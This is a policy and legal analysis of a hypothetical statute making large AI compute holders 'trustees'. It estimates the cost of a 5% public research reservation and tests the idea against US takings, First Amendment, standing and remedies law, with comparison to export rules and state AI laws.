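Suppose each honest security team would prevent $1 million of damage by using a restricted model, while each criminal who got access would cause $500 million. If one in every 1,000 applicants who pass the checks is a criminal, admitting all 1,000 prevents $999 million of damage and causes $500 million. If three in 1,000 are criminals, admitting them all prevents $997 million and causes $1.5 billion. In this invented example, a small improvement in vetting can make it reasonable to admit a group that it was previously reasonable to refuse. A trustee with both duties should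 therefore pay for better checks before turning whole groups away.

A developer left to itself may restrict access too much or too little. The public will blame it for an attack carried out with its model but will rarely hear about a flaw that nobody found because a defender had no access, which encourages excessive caution. But the need for revenue encourages it to grant access too freely, especially when a rival is about to release a similar model.

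Developers can also share benefits as money, which creates no risk of misuse. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that Sam Altman has floated giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Money can replace only part of what restricted access withholds. A fund could pay for a hospital's security repairs, but a biologist who needs a restricted model to answer her question would still be without it.

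The case for restricting access also weakens as other models catch up. While only one developer has a dangerous capability, keeping it from most people may prevent attacks. Once anyone can download an open model with the same capability, determined attackers will use that instead, and the restriction will mainly burden people who follow the rules. A trustee would have to review each restriction at fixed intervals and end it when it no longer protected anyone.

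## A trustee statute for large compute holders, tested against United States law

No legislature has made compute holders trustees, so a test of the idea has to start from an imagined law. The statute tested here is hypothetical. It would apply to any company that controls more than 100,000 advanced chips and would impose three duties:

1. The company must secure its chips and any model weights stored on them.
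2. It must avoid waste.
3. It must reserve 5% of its capacity, free of charge, for public-interest research projects that a federal agency selects.

The statute calls the company a "compute trustee" but lets it run the other 95% for its own profit. The company's directors therefore don't have to be loyal to the public and to stockholders at the same time.

### What the reservation would cost

For a company at the threshold, 5% is 5,000 chips, or 43.8 million chip-hours a year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the mid-October price of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds. At that rate, the company would give up about $120 million a year in rent. At the median advertised price of $3.53, the cost would be $155 million. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a block this large, because it comes from an index of actual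 rentals that gives more weight to bigger ones.

Newer chips cost more to rent. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* cites several higher rates, most from a SemiAnalysis report.

| Chip and type of price | Rate per chip-hour | Cost of 43.8 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $120 million |
| H100, median advertised rate | $3.53 | $155 million |
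| H200, SpaceX's reported offer for early 2027 | about $5 | $219 million |
| H200, transaction price | $6.53 | $286 million |
| Blackwell, SpaceX's reported rate for smaller customers | $10–$12 | $438–$526 million |

A company with a mixed fleet could cut its costs by roughly three quarters if it handed over H100s instead of Blackwells. The statute should therefore require the reserved chips to match the fleet's average performance.

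Lost rent also overstates what some companies would lose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose this year while the price of tokens, the units of text in which developers sell a model's output, plunged. A developer that sells tokens may therefore give up less income than the rental rate suggests, and a company whose chips would have sat idle gives up almost nothing.

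A law that uses a market price to set fines or compensation has to name the index. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. Under that method, the companies bound by the statute would have the most influence on the price used to set their own fines or compensation.

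### Are the duties definite enough?

Courts will not punish a company under a rule that gave it no fair notice of what it had to do. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency rulings against two networks for this reason.

A simple count treats old and new chips alike, but the statute could easily make the threshold precise by using total processing performance, as the November export rule does. By that measure, 100,000 H100s come to about 1.6 billion units. "Secure" is vague, but the agency could name a published security standard and have outside testers attack each site once a year.

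The statute also needs a numerical threshold for waste. It could say that a company wastes a working chip if it runs no job on it for more than 10% of the hours in a quarter. The market already discourages some idleness. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, relaying reporting by The Information, describes AI companies that regret renting so much capacity and now resell it. But gaps between tenants can still be large. Sen writes that Anthropic has reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. If those chips sat idle for 30 days, SpaceX would lose 36 million chip-hours, about four-fifths of what the reservation supplies in a year.

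A fair rule would excuse an owner that had publicly offered the chips at the market price. Stopping a company from running pointless jobs to look busy would be harder, because an auditor could detect them only by examining the work itself.

"Public-interest research" is the vaguest phrase in the statute, and broadcasting regulation shows what officials can do when "public interest" is left undefined. The statute could limit the reserve to universities, public hospitals and nonprofit laboratories that publish their results. The agency would score applications on published criteria. Hours still unclaimed a week ahead would go back to the company.

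### Is the reservation a taking?

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Research would easily count as a public use. Hren, in *The Case for Heightened Scrutiny*, notes that the Supreme Court accepted slum clearance in *Berman v. Parker* (1954) and a city's economic development plan in *Kelo v. New London* (2005) as public uses. The main dispute would be over whether the government had to pay.

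When a rule only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually decide whether it is a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court considered the whole property, not just the airspace, and found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

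Under the same approach, a compute holder would have lost 5% of its fleet's output, not the whole value of 5,000 chips. The security and waste duties would very probably survive this test. Companies that bought chips after the law passed would also struggle to claim that it upset their expectations.

But courts don't weigh these factors when the government appropriates property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop (47% in one year) without payment, for the government to sell or give away. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to any profit left over from the sales. The government argued that the growers had chosen to sell raisins and could have grown something else. The court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may grant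 in exchange for a share of the crop.

California had allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was also a taking, even though the access was only part-time.

These two cases make a free reservation hard to defend. Researchers chosen by the government would run their programs on private chips, and the owner couldn't keep them out. The smaller share, 5% rather than 47%, affects only how much the government owes.

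The government's best reply is that the company keeps possession of its chips and performs a service. Courts have long let legislatures require common carriers to serve the public at a regulated price. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court also distinguished an earlier case because the shopping centre in it was already open to the public. These arguments help the government against Amazon or Microsoft, which rent chips to outside customers, but much less against a company that uses its chips only for its own work.

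The reply is stronger if the researchers or the government pay a fair rate. The reservation would then resemble utility regulation, and even if a court still called it a taking, the payment might satisfy the Constitution. But at $2.74 an hour, 5% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates the hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $10 billion to $14 billion a year. The public would be buying computing time at the market price, and the statute would add only guaranteed access.

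The government would owe no compensation if the owner never had the right it claims to have lost. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) recognised this exception where "background principles" of property or nuisance law already limit what an owner may do. *Cedar Point* also accepted it for physical takings. But the public never held title to the chips, so it has no earlier claim that a background principle could preserve.

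*Horne* illustrates this point by distinguishing raisins from oysters. In an earlier case, the Court had let Maryland require oyster packers to give up part of their empty shells because wild oysters belonged to the state. Raisins were different because they were the growers' private property, and chips are private property too. Congress could not create the missing background principle by passing the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that a new law does not become a background principle just because someone buys the property afterwards.

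Background principles of property law might help the government defend the security duty. Nobody has a right to keep dangerous equipment in a way that injures the neighbours, so a company would have a weak claim for compensation if the government made it secure weights that could help attackers shut down a hospital.

### Permits, subsidies and taxes

A legislature might try to avoid the takings problem by making the reservation a condition of building a data centre. Three Supreme Court cases limit this. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their land. The Court held that such a condition must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), about a shop owner who wanted a larger store, added that the condition must be roughly proportional to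 the harm the project would cause. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee on a prefabricated house. The Court ruled that conditions set by legislatures must meet these tests too, but it didn't decide how closely a fee on a whole class of projects must be tailored to each project.

The reservation would probably fail. Refusing a permit would prevent a data centre's strain on the local grid and water supply, but it would not give any university more computing time. Conditions on emergency power use or water recycling would have a much better chance.

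A condition might also survive if it were attached to government help that the developer had no right to. Hren reports that a utility district in Quincy, Washington, took 84 properties to build electrical infrastructure for new AI data centres. He proposes that developers should need a federal certificate, like those for gas pipelines, before a data centre in a water-sensitive area can benefit from such seizures. A company that asks the government to take other people's land would have little ground to object if the certificate required something in return. But Hren also notes that data centres can go almost anywhere with enough power and connectivity, so a company could choose a site where it needed no certificate.

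Subsidies and tax relief are safer because a company can decline them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found no taking where a company knowingly gave the government trade secrets in return for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne*, the Court later read that decision as covering only valuable benefits that the government may withhold. A tax break is such a benefit, but permission to own a chip probably is not.

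Congress could also tax large holders and spend the money on computing time. A tax of $120 million would cost a company at the threshold about as much as the reservation, and at the October price the revenue would buy the same 43.8 million chip-hours. Courts do not treat an ordinary tax as a taking. The court acknowledged in *Horne* that two measures can cost an owner the same and still differ under the Constitution. The tax would have to cover all large holders, including those that do not sell AI models. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

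### Model access and the First Amendment

A duty to rent out chips regulates conduct much more than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools denied military recruiters the same access as other employers. Hosting the recruiters did not force the schools to endorse them. A cloud provider that runs a laboratory's calculations would find it even harder to argue that people will mistake the results for its own opinion.

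Extending the statute to models would raise harder questions. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is protected expression, and that a government may not interfere just to make the mix of opinions fairer.

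A developer could argue that training a model to answer in a certain way is at least as expressive as arranging a feed. Anthropic's constitution for Claude would be good evidence of such choices. But a developer's views are less closely tied to any one answer than an editor's views are to an article the editor chose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that the First Amendment might apply differently if a platform left its decisions to an AI system. In 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

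Because the law is so unsettled, the safest access duty would not regulate the model's answers. It could require a developer to give qualified laboratories the version it already supplies to other vetted users, on the same terms. A law that required the developer to make its model more balanced, or prohibited refusals to answer certain political questions, would be much more likely to fail in court. The old argument that scarcity justifies regulating speech would help little, because the Supreme Court has confined it to broadcasting.

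### Who could sue

Congress could write that "any person" may enforce the statute, but federal courts would dismiss most of those people's suits. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list that included suspected terrorists. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses could seek damages over the flags. The others had suffered no concrete harm, even though the bureau had broken a federal statute in handling their files.

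A citizen who was merely angry that Google had withheld its 5% would be in the same position as those others. A university laboratory that had won 200,000 hours from the agency and never received them could sue. A laboratory whose application was not properly considered would also have a reasonable case, because losing a chance to compete for a benefit can count as an injury. If the statute let qualified groups sue when the government failed to act, those groups would need members in the same position as one of these laboratories.

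State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing. A California version of the statute could let any resident sue, as California does for harm to Mono Lake. A citizen could also take a federal claim to a state court that allowed it, but the company could ask to move the case to federal court. The federal judge would then find no standing and send it back, so the two sides could spend months arguing over which court should hear the case.

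The federal government would be the most dependable plaintiff because it can enforce its own laws without showing a personal injury. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the statute, as it already lets them bring federal antitrust claims for their residents. Their task would be more specific than enforcing a charity's broad purpose. An attorney general could demand the usage logs, compare the compute hours supplied with the hours due, and ask a court to order delivery and a fine.

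### What a court could order

Judges can supervise access to private facilities, though they are often reluctant. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit competitors on reasonable terms or be broken up. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court warned that forced sharing can turn judges into "central planners" who set prices and quantities. The trustee statute would reduce that risk because Congress would fix the share, the agency would choose the projects, and the judge would decide only whether the company had delivered the compute.

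The judge could appoint a monitor to check compliance. After finding that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, a federal judge ordered it in 2025 to share some search data with qualified competitors. The judge also provided for a technical committee to help oversee the order. A compute monitor would need people who can read scheduling logs and tell a slow cluster from a sabotaged one. The court should choose these people, at the company's expense.

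Fines must exceed the value of the hours withheld. A company that withheld 10 million chip-hours would save $27.4 million at the October price, so a fine of the same amount would give it no financial reason to comply. A fine of twice the index price for each hour would make withholding more expensive than delivering. The agency might not be able to impose the fine itself. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, and a company would argue that the same right applied here.

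A court can remove an ordinary trustee because the trustee does not own the benefit of the property, whereas a compute holder does. If a court stripped a company of 100,000 chips worth an assumed $30,000 each, the company would lose $3 billion for withholding $120 million of service. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a man had failed to report taking abroad, because the loss was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A compute company would make the same argument. Temporary outside control of the 5,000 reserved chips would be a more realistic penalty and would not disturb other customers' work.

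### Subsidiaries, leases and foreign sites

A company could try to avoid the statute by dividing its chips among subsidiaries that each hold 99,000. The November export rule has language that would prevent this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule looks through to a customer's ultimate parent and adds up linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and it can reach chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer. The trustee statute could borrow all of these provisions, but it should leave out the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which The Vanguard USA describes, because a company can switch the same chips from ranking products to training a model.

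Leased chips are harder to count. Suppose a company owns 150,000 chips and rents 60,000 of them to a developer that owns another 30,000. If the statute counts only the chips a company uses, each company has 90,000 and neither owes any duty. If it counts only the chips a company owns, a developer that rents all its chips never owes any duty, however many it uses.

The statute could instead count leased chips towards both companies' totals. The tenant would owe the reservation on those chips if its own total was above the threshold, and otherwise the owner would. In the example, the owner would reserve 7,500 chips. The count should also use an average over the year, because a single-day count would be easy to manipulate when leases are short and either side can end them. According to Sen, Elon Musk describes SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic as fairly short and says either side can end them.

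Companies could also avoid the statute by using foreign sites. Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad, but courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. This statute would therefore have to state that it counts foreign chips. Researchers can work remotely, so a company could supply the compute hours from any country.

Another part of the export rule would make those chips easier to count. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Shipments to qualifying companies based in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Those reports would show the government where American companies were adding capacity in the five countries.

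A state acting alone would have less control. It could regulate data centres within its borders, but if it reserved their capacity for its own universities, companies could argue that it was discriminating against interstate commerce.

### What negligence and state AI laws already do

Negligence law already gives companies a reason to secure their chips and weights, without making anyone a trustee. A person injured by a company's carelessness can sue for damages, and courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If $20 million of extra security would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion theft from 2% to 1%, it would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year. A company that refused to spend the money would struggle to defend its choice.

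Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat negligent for sailing without a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly sailed without one. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal weight because courts can use them to judge what is reasonable. It also notes that nuclear operators can be liable for harm done by third parties if poor security made it possible. A similar rule for stolen model weights would strengthen the security duty considerably.

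Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main form of liability for frontier models, partly because it accounts better than the alternatives for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. He would let an injured person reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong. But he thinks the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their findings could help a plaintiff. He therefore calls for regulation in which the government or neutral experts check how developers look for and reduce those risks.

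Negligence law would not support the other two duties. Leaving a chip idle causes no legal injury, and a laboratory that can't get computing time generally has no claim against a company that never agreed to supply it.

State AI laws address part of the disclosure problem. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These reporting duties apply even when silence would help the developer in court, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern.

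These laws do less on auditing. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. It covers companies based on their revenue and the computation used to train their models, so a cloud provider with 500,000 chips that trains no frontier model is not covered, however poorly it guards its customers' model weights. A disclosure law based on the size of a company's chip fleet would cover such a provider, and the government would need the same information to enforce a compute tax.

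Any required disclosures should be factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A company would have a much weaker free speech objection to reporting its chip count, idle hours and security incidents.

SB 53 also addresses the shortage of research capacity by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The plan depends on money from the legislature, so researchers could wait a long time for the cluster, but it would not take any computing time from private companies.
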